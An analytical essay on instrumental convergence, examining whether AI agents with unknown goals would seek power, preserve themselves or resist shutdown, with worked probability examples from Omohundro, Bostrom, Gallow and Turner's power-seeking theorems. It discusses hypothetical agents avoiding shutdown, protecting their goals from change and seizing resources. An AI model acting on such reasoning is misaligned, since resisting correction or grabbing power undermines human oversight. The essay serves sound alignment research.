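# Weak and strong instrumental convergence: how likely power-seeking must be to predict harmful AI behaviour

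## What does instrumental convergence claim, and when is the claim weak or strong?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different aims will find many of the same means useful. For example, an agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to fill warehouses with paperclips can both do more if they stay in operation, have money and computing power, and cannot be stopped. The idea matters in the study of artificial intelligence (AI) because it seems to allow predictions about machines whose aims nobody knows. If almost any aim gives an agent a reason to gain power, then a capable AI system may try to gain it at people's expense, even though no one designed it to. Many arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe rely on a premise of this kind.

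"AI agents tend to seek power" might mean that power would help them, that they would seek it somewhat more often than they would by chance, or that we should expect them to seek it. What the premise can support depends on which of these it means. Proving a weak version does not prove a strong one, yet the literature often switches between them.

### Goals, means and expected utility

A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps with a final goal. For example, a robot's only final goal might be to bring its owner a cup of coffee. The robot doesn't value walking to the kitchen or keeping its battery charged for their own sake, but it needs to do both to bring the coffee, so both are instrumental goals. Staying in working order is also an instrumental goal because, as the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts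 it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Tarsney 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*).

Agents seldom know for certain what their actions will lead to, and the standard way to choose under this uncertainty is to maximise *expected utility*. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values the agent assigns to the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow writes this for an action A as the sum of D(W) × P_A(W) over every way W the world might turn out, where D(W) measures how well W satisfies the agent's desires and P_A(W) is the agent's probability for W on the supposition that it does A. Suppose the robot values delivered coffee at 1 and undelivered coffee at 0. If the stairs get it to the kitchen and back nine times in ten, and the lift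 eight times in ten, the stairs have an expected utility of 0.9 and the lift 0.8, so the robot takes the stairs. Letting somebody switch it off in the hallway has an expected utility of 0.

This arithmetic does not determine the final goal. A robot with the same abilities but the goal of emptying cups would plan just as well to pour the coffee down the sink. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, which says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a highly intelligent machine could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid may not remain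 intelligent for long. The thesis covers only which combinations are possible, not how easily engineers could give a machine a particular goal.

Bostrom saw three ways to predict what a superintelligent machine will do, even if it could have any final goal. Its designers may have succeeded in giving it a goal that they know. If it was copied from a human brain, it may have kept human motives. And even without knowing its final goal, we may be able to work out some of its instrumental goals, if they would help with a wide enough range of final goals. Instrumental convergence thus began as a method of prediction, so it is fair to ask how accurate its predictions are.

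### From useful to pursued

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His favourite example was a chess-playing robot. He explained the reasoning briefly in a conference talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot can play no more chess once somebody switches it off, so by its own values any action that lets this happen is very bad, and it will work hard to prevent it. AI systems will also want space, time, matter and energy, because these help with almost every goal. Omohundro expected the robot to break into other machines, copy itself and steal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) later reduced the case for self-protection to one line about a chess player that cannot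 play while turned off.

Bostrom adopted the idea but disliked the word "drive". He observed that people don't have a drive to file tax returns, yet filing one is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, because it averts trouble that would get in the way of much else that they want.

Omohundro's reasoning moves quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. He makes the same move in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a paper on his website, where a chess robot needs computing resources and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, and it "will therefore develop subgoals" to acquire more. Bostrom put this step into the official statement of the thesis. He wrote that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying that these instrumental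 values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His candidates were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Later writers added power, and Tarsney notes that many if not all of the other candidates amount to forms of it.

Instrumental convergence involves two claims, the first of which is presented as implying the second. The *usefulness claim* is that having power (or resources, or a working body) would help with most final goals. The *pursuit claim* is that, for most final goals, an agent with that goal would in fact seek power. Gallow calls them the "convergent instrumental value thesis" and the "instrumental convergence thesis", and the philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls them "Goal Realization" and "Goal Pursuit". Any forecast about AI behaviour needs the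 pursuit claim.

Gallow argues that something can be useful to an agent without the agent being likely to pursue it. He uses himself as an example. A billion dollars might well help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take, and because he might fail anyway. The same can be true of the coffee robot. Suppose that owning the building would raise its chance of delivering the coffee from 0.9 to 0.99, because it would face no locked doors or queue for the lift. Suppose also that trying to buy the building would take all morning, succeed one time in a thousand, and leave the coffee undelivered whenever it failed. Trying would then have an expected utility of 0.001 × 0.99, or about 0.001, compared with 0.9 for not trying, so a rational robot would not try to buy the building.

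The usefulness claim compares having a thing with lacking it. The pursuit claim compares trying to get the thing with everything else the agent might do instead, taking into account the resources the attempt would take and the chance that it fails. GreaterWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, a wiki entry from the LessWrong online community that is sympathetic to the idea, warns against inferring that a strategy is convergent just because it beats doing nothing. If you want to get to San Francisco, paying the entry's author $20,000 for a plane ticket would serve your goal better than staying at home, but paying someone else $400 would serve it better still.

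Bostrom offered some support for the step, writing that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise the instrumental reasons it has. This covers agents that overlook a good plan, but not a case like the robot's, in which the agent sees that power would help and also sees a better use of its time.

The inference is still in use. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets it out for self-preservation. For a wide range of final goals and situations, agents would improve their chances of achieving their goals by preserving themselves. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation, and therefore likely to avoid shutdown. The paper notes that the argument needs further assumptions to support a conclusion about catastrophe. But even the step from self-preservation being useful to agents being likely to pursue it needs the assumption that trying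 to preserve itself is usually the best thing the agent can do.

Several recent authors avoid the inference by leaving the claim about pursuit out of their definitions. Thorstad collects three examples. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 survey by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, defines instrumental convergence as the claim that certain subgoals, such as acquiring resources and resisting shutdown, are "useful for achieving a wide variety of final goals". Leonard Dung, also in 2024, writes of goals that are instrumentally useful for a wide range of final goals and situations. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales attribute to Bostrom the view that survival, resources and technology are useful for achieving almost any final goal, but omit the second half of his sentence, which is about pursuit. Defining the term this way is legitimate and makes the thesis easier to defend. But the power-seeking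 argument that Bales and colleagues review concludes that advanced AI systems are, under certain assumptions, "likely to engage in dangerous power-seeking behavior". If the thesis is only about usefulness, the argument needs other premises to reach that conclusion.

### Degrees of strength

The pursuit claim comes in several strengths. Suppose an observer knows that an agent is rational and which n actions it can take, but knows nothing about its final goals. Let A be a power-seeking action, and let P(A) be the probability the observer should assign to the agent choosing A. If there is some way to measure shares of possible final goals, P(A) can be thought of as the share that make A the best choice. The *chance baseline* is 1/n, the probability A would have if every action were equally likely.

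| Strength | Exact reading | With ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness claim | For most final goals, the agent is more likely to achieve the goal with power than without it | No figure for any action follows |
| Weak convergence | P(A) is greater than 1/n | Above 10% |
| Strong convergence | P(A) is greater than 1/2 | Above 50% |
| Near certainty | P(A) is close to 1 | 90% or more, say |
| Likely catastrophic pursuit | P(C) is greater than 1/2, where C is seeking power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if it succeeded | Above 50% for C |

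The GreaterWrong wiki entry applies the term "instrumentally convergent" to a class of strategies only if at least 90% of utility functions (the numbers an agent attaches to outcomes) seem likely to have their best available strategy in that class. This is a demanding standard. According to the entry, such a claim describes the space of possible agents and does not predict what a particular laboratory will build.

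Unlike the other entries, catastrophic pursuit concerns how much power the agent seeks. Seeking power catastrophically is one way of seeking power, so P(C) can't exceed the probability that the agent seeks any power, and it can be far smaller. Thorstad, for example, hopes to receive his salary every month but has no plans to rob a bank. Similarly, an observer could be 95% sure that an agent will seek some additional resources but think there is a 1% chance that it will try to take over the world.

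It is easy to move from the weakest version of the claim to the strongest without noticing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a paper critical of the standard view, summarises that view as starting from the observation that power and resources help with any goal, then concluding that future superintelligent agents will do "everything they can" to get them. Many defenders would want to qualify this summary. The wiki entry, for example, limits the claim to a vast majority of possible goals, and says it holds only by default.

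Bostrom's wording does not settle how strong the claim is. His official statement refers to "many" intelligent agents, which might be a small fraction of them, since a thousand agents in a million are many but only 0.1 per cent. Just before that statement, however, he says there are some instrumental goals that "almost any" intelligent agent is likely to pursue, which sounds like near certainty. A reader can therefore accept the weaker version of the thesis without accepting the stronger one.

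### Where weak and strong part

When an agent has only two options, weak and strong convergence are equivalent. Chance is 1/2, so any action more likely than chance is also more likely than not. Much of the intuitive appeal of instrumental convergence comes from two-option choices, such as whether to stay on or shut down, or whether to take resources.

With three options, the baseline falls to about 33%, so an action with a probability of 40% satisfies weak convergence but not strong convergence. With ten options, the baseline is 10%. If one of the ten actions is seizing control of a power station and it has a probability of 15%, it is one and a half times as likely as chance. It may well be the most likely single action, since the other nine average about 9.4% each. Yet anyone who predicts that the agent will seize the power station should expect to be wrong 85% of the time. In general,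 strong convergence implies weak convergence, because 1/2 is never less than 1/n when there are at least two options. Weak convergence doesn't imply strong convergence when there are three or more options, and the range of probabilities above chance but below 1/2 widens with every option added.

Gallow gives the example of being asked to pick a number between one and a billion. He is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people favour round numbers, but he is still not at all likely to pick 500,000,000. Even if the round number were a thousand times likelier than chance, its probability would be only one in a million. When the baseline probability is tiny, an outcome can be far likelier than the baseline and still be very unlikely.

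A proof that agents are more likely than not to choose a power-seeking action over each alternative in a pair does not show that they are likely to choose it from a larger menu. Suppose an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to a fixed weight. The power-seeking action has a weight of 1.5, and nine alternatives have a weight of 1 each. The agent would choose the power-seeking action over any single alternative with probability 1.5/2.5, or 60%, but would choose it from the full menu of ten with probability 1.5/10.5, or about 14%.

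The probabilities of separate actions add up, so a critic who shows that each particular way of seeking power is improbable has not shown that power-seeking is improbable overall. If four of the ten actions are power-seeking and the agent takes each with a probability of 15%, it has a 60% chance of seeking power. The baseline also rises, to 40%, but the agent's chance of seeking power is still above it.

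How likely an action is to be useful for most goals depends on how broadly the action is described, as GreaterWrong's entry explains. "Acquire resources" is broad, and a strategy that acquires none seems unlikely to be best for most goals. "Acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" is narrow, and some other strategy is probably better. The entry gives the example of a capable player who must choose, at the start of a game, between gathering more resources later and never gathering any, and it puts a high probability on the former. That may well be right, but the probability is high because the broad category includes harmless actions as well as dangerous ones. An agent that orders a second battery, for example, has gathered more resources. To use such an estimate to predict harm, one must know how much of the probability belongs to the harmful actions.

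### Whose "weak" and whose "strong"

Authors use these terms differently, and Gallow's own usage shifts slightly. He introduces convergence as a "better than 1/𝑛 probability" of choosing an act from a menu of n, and adds that this need not make the agent more likely to choose the act than not. This is weak convergence. A page later, he describes convergence as giving some choices "better than even odds", which is strong convergence for any menu of more than two acts. In his example of a choice among three acts, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%, so the most likely act has a probability above one third but well below one half.

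The slip matters most where Gallow denies convergence. He concludes that most of Bostrom's candidates are not convergent "even in this weak sense", and explains that we should not give better than even odds that an agent will make choices that promote its survival or its resources. When the agent has many options, this explanation is a much weaker claim than the conclusion, because an action could have less than even odds and still be several times likelier than chance.

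Tarsney paraphrases the informal idea as the claim that a rational agent with randomly generated final goals is more likely than not to pursue a given thing. His formal definitions cover only choices between two options, and they come in three grades: the more powerful option is at least as likely to be chosen as the other ("weak" convergence), more likely to be chosen ("strict") or certain to be chosen ("absolute"). Because there are only two options, his strict grade meets the standards for both weak and strong convergence. His weak grade may meet neither, because a 50% tie satisfies it. Thorstad uses "strong" for a version of the thesis on which agents would probably seek power to a catastrophic degree, so his term covers the amount of power as well as the probability of seeking it.

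From here on, *weak convergence* means that an action is more likely than its chance baseline when the agent's goals are unknown. *Strong convergence* means that the action is likely enough to predict, which requires it to be at least more likely than not. Tarsney's grades are labelled with his name, and Thorstad's version is called *catastrophic pursuit*.

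## If an agent's goals were random, which choices would become more likely?

Weak and strong convergence are both claims about P(A), the probability that an agent with unknown goals will choose a given action. Gallow tries to calculate such probabilities in *Instrumental Divergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). He treats the agent's goals as random, specifies a decision, and works out how often each action would be the rational one. The bias toward particular actions ranges from none to near certainty, depending mostly on whether the decision leads to further decisions.

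### How to draw a goal at random

Gallow begins with a finite set of worlds, each a complete way that things might turn out. He represents the agent's desires (his word for its final goals) with the function D from his expected-utility formula, which gives each world W a number D(W). An agent that wants paperclips, for example, gives high numbers to worlds with many paperclips. As Gallow explained in a GreaterWrong discussion of his draft, each world includes all of history, so D also covers worlds in which the agent dies early or never exists. An agent can give those worlds high numbers too.

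An observer who doesn't know D can still assign probabilities to what it might be. In Gallow's terms, the agent's desires are "sampled randomly" when those probabilities meet three conditions:

- The expected value of D(W) is the same number, μ, for every world.
- D(W) is as likely to be a given amount above μ as the same amount below it.
- Learning how much the agent values some worlds gives the observer no information about how much it values the others.

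These conditions are meant to capture the orthogonality thesis, under which knowing that an agent is intelligent gives no reason to expect some goals over others. Several readers on GreaterWrong doubted the third condition, because an agent would presumably value similar worlds similarly. Gallow himself also questions whether an intelligent machine must have desires at all, and whether training a machine for a task would make it more likely to want to do that task. He grants both points to the defenders of instrumental convergence to see what follows.

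He assigns no probabilities to decisions because he knows of no natural way to specify all the decisions an agent could face. Some of his results hold for every decision, but the rest hold only for decisions with a particular structure, so applying those to AI requires a view about which decisions an AI system will face.

### One-off choices

Suppose the agent makes only one choice. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desire functions favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. For instance, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would not hoard resources, because that would delay the milk. Gallow treats this result as preliminary, because instrumental convergence is a claim about what is likely, and even infinitely many exceptions can have a low combined probability.

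His next result is that random desires are exactly as likely to favour A over B as to favour B over A, whatever the two acts are. Any desire function that favours A can be reflected around the average, μ, so that a world three points above μ is now three points below it. The reflected function favours B by the same margin and is just as likely as the original, so the two preferences are equally likely.

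In a one-off choice between staying on and shutting down, an observer should therefore give each option a probability of 50%. The agent compares two sets of outcomes, and random desires are as likely to favour one set as the other. Staying on is supposed to help with almost any goal because of what the agent can do afterwards, but in a one-off choice the agent does nothing afterwards.

With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to have the highest expected utility. If an act has only one possible outcome, its expected utility is a single random number. If it has four possible outcomes, its expected utility is a weighted average of four random numbers, and averages tend to fall near the middle. For example, one die shows a six one time in six, but four dice average six only one time in 1,296. An act needs an unusually high expected utility to be the best of several, so acts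 with predictable outcomes are more often the best, and for the same reason more often the worst.

Gallow makes this exact by assuming that the observer's probabilities for D(W) follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ for every world. The standard deviation of A's expected utility is then σ × ‖P_A‖, where ‖P_A‖ is the square root of the sum of P_A(W)² over all worlds. ‖P_A‖ is 1 for an act with a certain outcome, about 0.71 for an even gamble over two worlds, and 0.5 for an even gamble over four. The higher ‖P_A‖ is, the less the act "leaves up to chance", and the more likely it is to be the best act available.

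These three acts would reproduce, in order, the 38%, 33% and 29% in his example. So even when an act leaves nothing to chance, its probability is less than five percentage points above its baseline.

The result about pairs also implies that no act in a one-off decision can have a probability above 1/2 of being best, however many options there are. To be best, an act has to be better than every alternative, and it is better than any particular alternative only half the time. On these assumptions, one-off choices can therefore show weak convergence on a single act but never strong convergence.

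Gallow also proves that in a decision with n acts, the agent has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) of choosing each act. The agent chooses an act if its expected utility is higher than that of each of the other n − 1 acts. The act has an even chance of exceeding any one of them, so if these comparisons were independent, it would exceed them all with a probability of 1/2^(n−1). But an act that exceeds one alternative probably has a high expected utility, which makes it more likely to exceed the next, so its true probability is at least this high. The minimum is 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four. With ten it is about 0.2%, which rules out very little. The proof applies to what he calls "grand world" decisions, in which the description of each world includes what the agent chose.

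The bias towards predictable acts doesn't clearly favour the goals on Bostrom's list. Gallow suggests that an agent may leave more to chance by improving its own cognition, because it can't foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer. And if the agent is novel and disruptive, its survival may make the future harder to predict than its death would.

### Choices that lead to further choices

Power is mostly useful for later choices, so sequential decisions matter more. In these, an agent can form a *contingency plan*, which specifies what it will do in each situation it might reach. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should treat such plans. A "resolute" agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a different action looks better later. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what its future self would choose at each later stage and takes that into account when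 choosing now. An agent that can bind its future self, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast, will behave like a resolute one.

In Gallow's example *Take or Wait*, an agent is offered a large collection of prizes, one per day. Each day it can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. For simplicity, suppose that there are ten prizes, that the agent knows what they all are, that there is no penalty for waiting, and that the values it places on the prizes are independent draws from the same distribution. Each prize then has a 10% chance of being the one it most wants, so on the first day the agent takes the prize 10% of the time and waits 90% of the time.

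On the first day the agent has two options, so the chance baseline for waiting is 50%. The actual probability of 90% counts as strong convergence, and with a hundred prizes it would be 99%. The ceiling of 1/2 still applies to each contingency plan, but nine of the ten plans begin with waiting, and their probabilities add up. A sophisticated agent is also 90% likely to wait, because it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. The first prize has an even chance against each of them, but only one chance in ten of beating them all.

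The two biases can therefore differ greatly in size. Removing all uncertainty from one act in a three-way choice barely raises its probability above the baseline, whereas keeping nine more prizes available makes waiting nearly certain. An observer who knows only that random goals produce a bias towards some action can't tell whether to predict that action.

### Plans that share a first step

*Take or Wait* is also relevant to the main objection to Gallow's draft in a discussion on GreaterWrong. A commenter compared two plans, each a list of a million actions. One consists entirely of small edits to the world. The other begins by improving technology and continues with edits that the technology has made larger. An agent with random goals is equally likely to prefer either plan. But nearly all of the best plans could still begin by improving technology. The commenter took instrumental convergence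 to be a claim about first steps, and concluded that the result about pairs of plans is irrelevant to it.

This warning is correct, and in the discussion Gallow makes the mistake it describes. Asked whether almost every goal other than suicide favours self-preservation, Gallow replied that for any plan that preserves the agent and any other plan, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. That is true, but we can't infer from it what share of the best plans involve staying alive. In *Take or Wait*, random desires are as likely to favour taking the first prize as any one of the other nine plans, yet the agent almost always waits.

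His sequential results therefore already show that a shared first step can be very likely when no single plan is, but not that acquiring technology or resources is like waiting for a better prize. In the discussion on GreaterWrong, he described two opposing effects. If power leads to more choices, more plans begin with seeking power, which makes seeking it more likely. But those plans may also be less predictable, which makes seeking power less likely. He said he had no idea which effect would be larger in the commenter's case.

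Suppose that the first of the ten prizes is on display, but each of the other nine is in a sealed box that is equally likely to contain any of four things, and the agent learns what is in a box only after taking it. Under his normal-distribution model, the probability of waiting then falls from 90% to about 76%. With a hundred possible things in each box, it falls to about 56%. It can't fall below 50%, because the agent has an even chance of preferring any one box to the first prize, and it has nine boxes to choose from.

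Uncertainty can reverse the bias towards first steps that open more plans when both options open several. Suppose one step leads to a choice of three certain outcomes, and another to a choice of four gambles over a hundred outcomes each. The agent takes the step with the certain outcomes about 84% of the time. Predicting whether an agent will seek power therefore requires knowing how reliably each plan leads to a particular outcome, as well as how many plans power opens.

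The commenter then proposed a test in which neither pressure applies. Every outcome is certain, and the agent has the same number of actions whether or not it improves its technology. The improvement only increases the size of each edit from 0.01 to 0.1. The commenter expected that, under most random goals, the agent would improve its technology first.

Under Gallow's conditions, with the same distribution of values for every world, larger edits would not become more likely. If the agent's value for each complete history is a separate random draw, and each first step leads to equally many histories, then each first step is equally likely to lead to the best one. Larger edits would have an advantage only if the agent valued similar worlds similarly, as it would if it wanted some quantity to be as high as possible. The disagreement about this example is therefore about whether the values of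 different worlds are independent. Where power does give the agent more distinct outcomes to choose from, there can be a large bias even if those values are independent, as *Take or Wait* shows.

### Keeping and changing goals

Gallow's analysis supports only one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of an agent's own goals. Gallow imagines an agent that will later choose between two prizes, a and b. Before that, it can keep its present desires or replace them with ones that make it prefer a. It will certainly get a if it replaces them, and whichever prize it now prefers if it keeps them.

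An agent that cares only about the prize never has a reason to change its desires. If it prefers a, it is indifferent between changing and keeping them, and if it prefers b, it wants to keep them. But an agent might also care about whether its desires change. It then has three possible worlds to compare: it keeps its desires and gets a, it keeps them and gets b, or it changes them and gets a. Changing is best only if the agent values the third world more than the other two.

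Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50% likely to keep its desires, but gives no exact figure. If the values of the three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability is two in three, because each world is equally likely to be the best and the agent can reach two of them by keeping its desires. The probability rises with the number of options the agent will have later. If there were ten prizes, and the new desires still led to one particular prize, keeping the old desires would be best ten times in eleven.

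This is a bias against changing desires, which is not quite the same as a bias towards continuing to have them. When a reader suggested that preserving a goal implies preserving oneself, Gallow pointed out that an agent that dies hasn't changed its desires. In some decisions, though, changing desires is clearly best. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only to press the left-hand button of two as many times as possible, but pressing it makes the agent want to press the right-hand one instead, so it can't act on its goal without giving it up.

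*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the standard argument for goal preservation, which concerns an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function. According to this argument, if the agent is intelligent enough to foresee that an action would alter that function, it will never choose the action, because it would then stop maximising the function. This is a stronger claim than the result of the model just described, in which one random goal in three favours the change.

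Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the argument altogether in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to the ends one has, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, and they argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a means it needs for a goal it has.

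In one of their examples, which a critic retells in slightly simplified form, a woman called Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose the goal before she finishes unless she presses a button on the first day, and she doesn't press it. She works on the wall on the first day, while she still has the goal. She does no painting on the second day, but by then she no longer has the goal. On this view, she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

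The critic replies, on the LessWrong forum, that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it won't be unless she keeps her goal. Pressing the button is a necessary means to her end, and she doesn't take it. Southan and colleagues answer a version of this objection by saying that means-rationality doesn't forbid an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes. The critic responds that means-irrationality is not taking the necessary means, whether or not a failure follows, and that Marian doesn't take them while she still has the goal.

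The critic seems to be right about agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent chooses using its present D, which rates entire histories, including the one in which the wall stays half painted. If keeping the goal has a higher expected utility when the agent chooses, giving it up at that moment is irrational. The timing argument does not change the two-in-three figure.

Other commenters said that the argument works only for myopic agents, which don't look beyond the present step. One commenter contrasted an agent that judges each future moment by the values it has now with an agent that judges it by the values it will have then. The second kind would not protect its present values and would want to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy, if it could. Southan denied that the paper depends on either kind of agent, or on any particular utility function.

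Southan also made clear that the paper claims only that abandoning a goal is not irrational, and does not predict what agents will do. Preserving a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and so is usually rational. Even if the paper is correct, most rational agents might still keep their goals. A commenter suggested that developers will probably build AI systems that judge the future by their present values, because humans roughly do this and current systems seem to do it a bit too. Southan found this plausible, but noted that it is a claim about which agents people are likely to build, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to hold even for a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

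### More choices without survival

An agent biased towards having more choices later won't necessarily protect its own life, even though dying would leave it with no choices. Gallow gives a counterexample based on Russian roulette. At each stage, the agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round that has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option at the first stage, while many plans begin by playing. Gallow stipulates that the agent is resolute and equally likely to choose any plan, so it will probably play.

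Suppose the game allows at most nine rounds. There are ten plans, from playing no rounds to playing all nine. If each plan has a probability of 10%, the agent plays the first round 90% of the time, just as it waits 90% of the time in *Take or Wait*. Averaged over the ten plans, it survives the game only about half the time, although it could have guaranteed its survival.

The example is artificial. Longer plans leave more to chance, so the bias towards predictable outcomes should make them less likely than stipulated. According to Gallow, a sophisticated agent is also more likely than a resolute one to take the safe option at the first stage, though it too will probably play. And few real dangers give survivors more choices while leaving no further choices to anyone who stays safe. But the example does prove that an option can offer more *possible* choices without offering more *guaranteed*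 ones, and that random goals can favour such an option even when it puts survival at risk.

### From the biases to catastrophe

Gallow doubts that any of his three biases makes human extinction the likely result of building a superintelligence, even if its goals are random. A reader on GreaterWrong asked whether an agent that prefers predictable outcomes would want to eliminate other agents, since the world would be more predictable without them. He replied that a predictable world afterwards doesn't make the attempt predictable. A plan to kill everyone depends at many points on people's reactions, which are hard to foresee.

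The bias towards more choices has similarly uncertain implications. Gallow grants that humans might threaten the agent's existence, and so its later choices. But other deliberating agents also force it to make decisions, so a world without them might give it fewer choices. He also grants that the bias towards keeping its desires may make an agent unlikely to let people shut it down to change its desires. But eliminating those people isn't necessarily the agent's best option, since they might also help it get what it wants.

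He therefore concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome, and that learning more will require empirical work on which goals future AI systems are likely to have. This is a fair assessment of what he has proved, because none of the three biases favours catastrophic pursuit without further assumptions about the decision, and he shows that those assumptions could easily be false.

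Gallow's verdict that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false" is less well supported. He argues that for most of the means on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which an agent with random desires is no more likely to pursue them than not. But Bostrom claimed only that these means are useful in a wide range of situations and that many agents are likely to pursue them. A defender can accept exceptions such as the roulette game and still hold that most important decisions are more like *Take or Wait*. To refute that, Gallow would need to show how common the exceptions are, and he has not assigned probabilities to decisions.

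## What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and how large a majority do they give?

In Gallow's *Take or Wait*, an agent with random goals nearly always waits, because waiting keeps most of the prizes available. If staying switched on is like waiting, then most agents should avoid shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* for agents that act perfectly in a world they fully understand. The version published in 2021 proves that a majority of goals favour keeping options open, but it counts a tie as a majority. Later work gives the size of the majority, which can range from half of goals to almost all of them.

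### The model

Turner and colleagues model the world as a *Markov decision process*, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The process has a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees exactly which state it is in and chooses an action. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the state is the screen, and the actions are directions of movement.

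A *reward function* R assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number at every step it spends there. R represents the agent's final goal, as D does for Gallow, except that it values individual states instead of complete histories. The *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, so with γ = 0.5 a reward one step away counts half as much as it would now, and one two steps away counts a quarter as much. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. A *policy* gives an action for every state, and an *optimal policy* earns the highest possible total discounted reward.

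Suppose the coffee robot is in a hallway. It can step into a cupboard, where it switches off for good, or walk on to a lobby. From the lobby it must go to either the kitchen or the library, where it stays forever. The cupboard, kitchen and library are *end states*, because the robot can't leave them. Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* explains the theory using a game with the same structure, in which the end states are candy, chocolate and hugging a friend.

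### Power as average attainable value

By power, Turner and colleagues mean the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions, and write this measure in capitals:

POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E_{R∼D}[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state and D is a probability distribution over reward functions. V*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from s when the reward function is R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. E is the average over reward functions, weighted by their probabilities under D. If every future reward were 1, the discounted total would be γ + γ² + …, or γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step.

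Suppose D draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the cupboard, the robot receives the same reward forever, so the cupboard's POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. In the lobby, the robot can choose the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. For a very patient robot, the hallway offers the best of three draws, which averages 3/4. In general, a choice of m end states gives a POWER of m/(m + 1), so each extra option adds less than the one before.

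An action seeks POWER relative to another action if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Agents also use up power. In Turner's post, a clown seeks POWER by stealing millions of dollars, then loses it by burning the money. People likewise save money to spend it later, so we can't expect to prove that optimal agents always keep as much POWER as possible.

An action that leads to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal either. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to want to reach any of three towns. A distant junction has roads to all three, and a nearby crossing has roads to two of them. The junction leaves more options open, but the crossing is the better choice for two of the three towns. Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second action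 is optimal with probability 2/3. They therefore prove separately that keeping options open tends to increase POWER and that keeping options open tends to be optimal.

### Swapping the rewards

Suppose the robot is so patient that only its end state matters. If its rewards are 10 for the cupboard, 5 for the kitchen and 0 for the library, it will switch itself off. If we swap the rewards of the cupboard and the kitchen, it will walk to the kitchen instead. The same swap turns every reward function that favours the cupboard into one that favours the lobby, and it never turns two different functions into the same one. So the functions that favour the cupboard can't outnumber those that favour the lobby.

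The argument doesn't work in reverse. If the library has the highest reward, swapping the cupboard and the kitchen doesn't change that, so the robot walks on before and after the swap.

Turner and colleagues extend this argument from single end states to whole regions. For each policy, they record how often the agent would visit each state, discounting later visits. One region contains a *copy* of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every record for the smaller region into a record for the larger one. Swapping the rewards of the same pairs then turns any goal that favours the smaller region into one that favours the larger.

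One version of their result holds at every discount rate, but it requires the copy to match everything worth doing in the smaller region, including the timing of each visit, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is hard to satisfy. Their shutdown result instead covers agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. For these agents, rewards along the way make no difference, so only the places where the agent can settle need to match. Such agents tend not to settle in any given state if they could settle in others. A robot might still pass through the middle of a room, but it tends to avoid a shutdown state altogether because it can't leave. Turner and colleagues leave open whether this result about optimal choices extends to agents with discount rates slightly below 1.

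### What "most" means

The claim that "most reward functions" favour seeking power has a technical meaning. Each probability distribution over reward functions, including one that gives a single function all the probability, belongs to a set of distributions that differ only in which states receive which rewards. A larger region does better than a smaller one for "most" distributions if every such set has at least as many distributions where the larger region does strictly better as where it does strictly worse.

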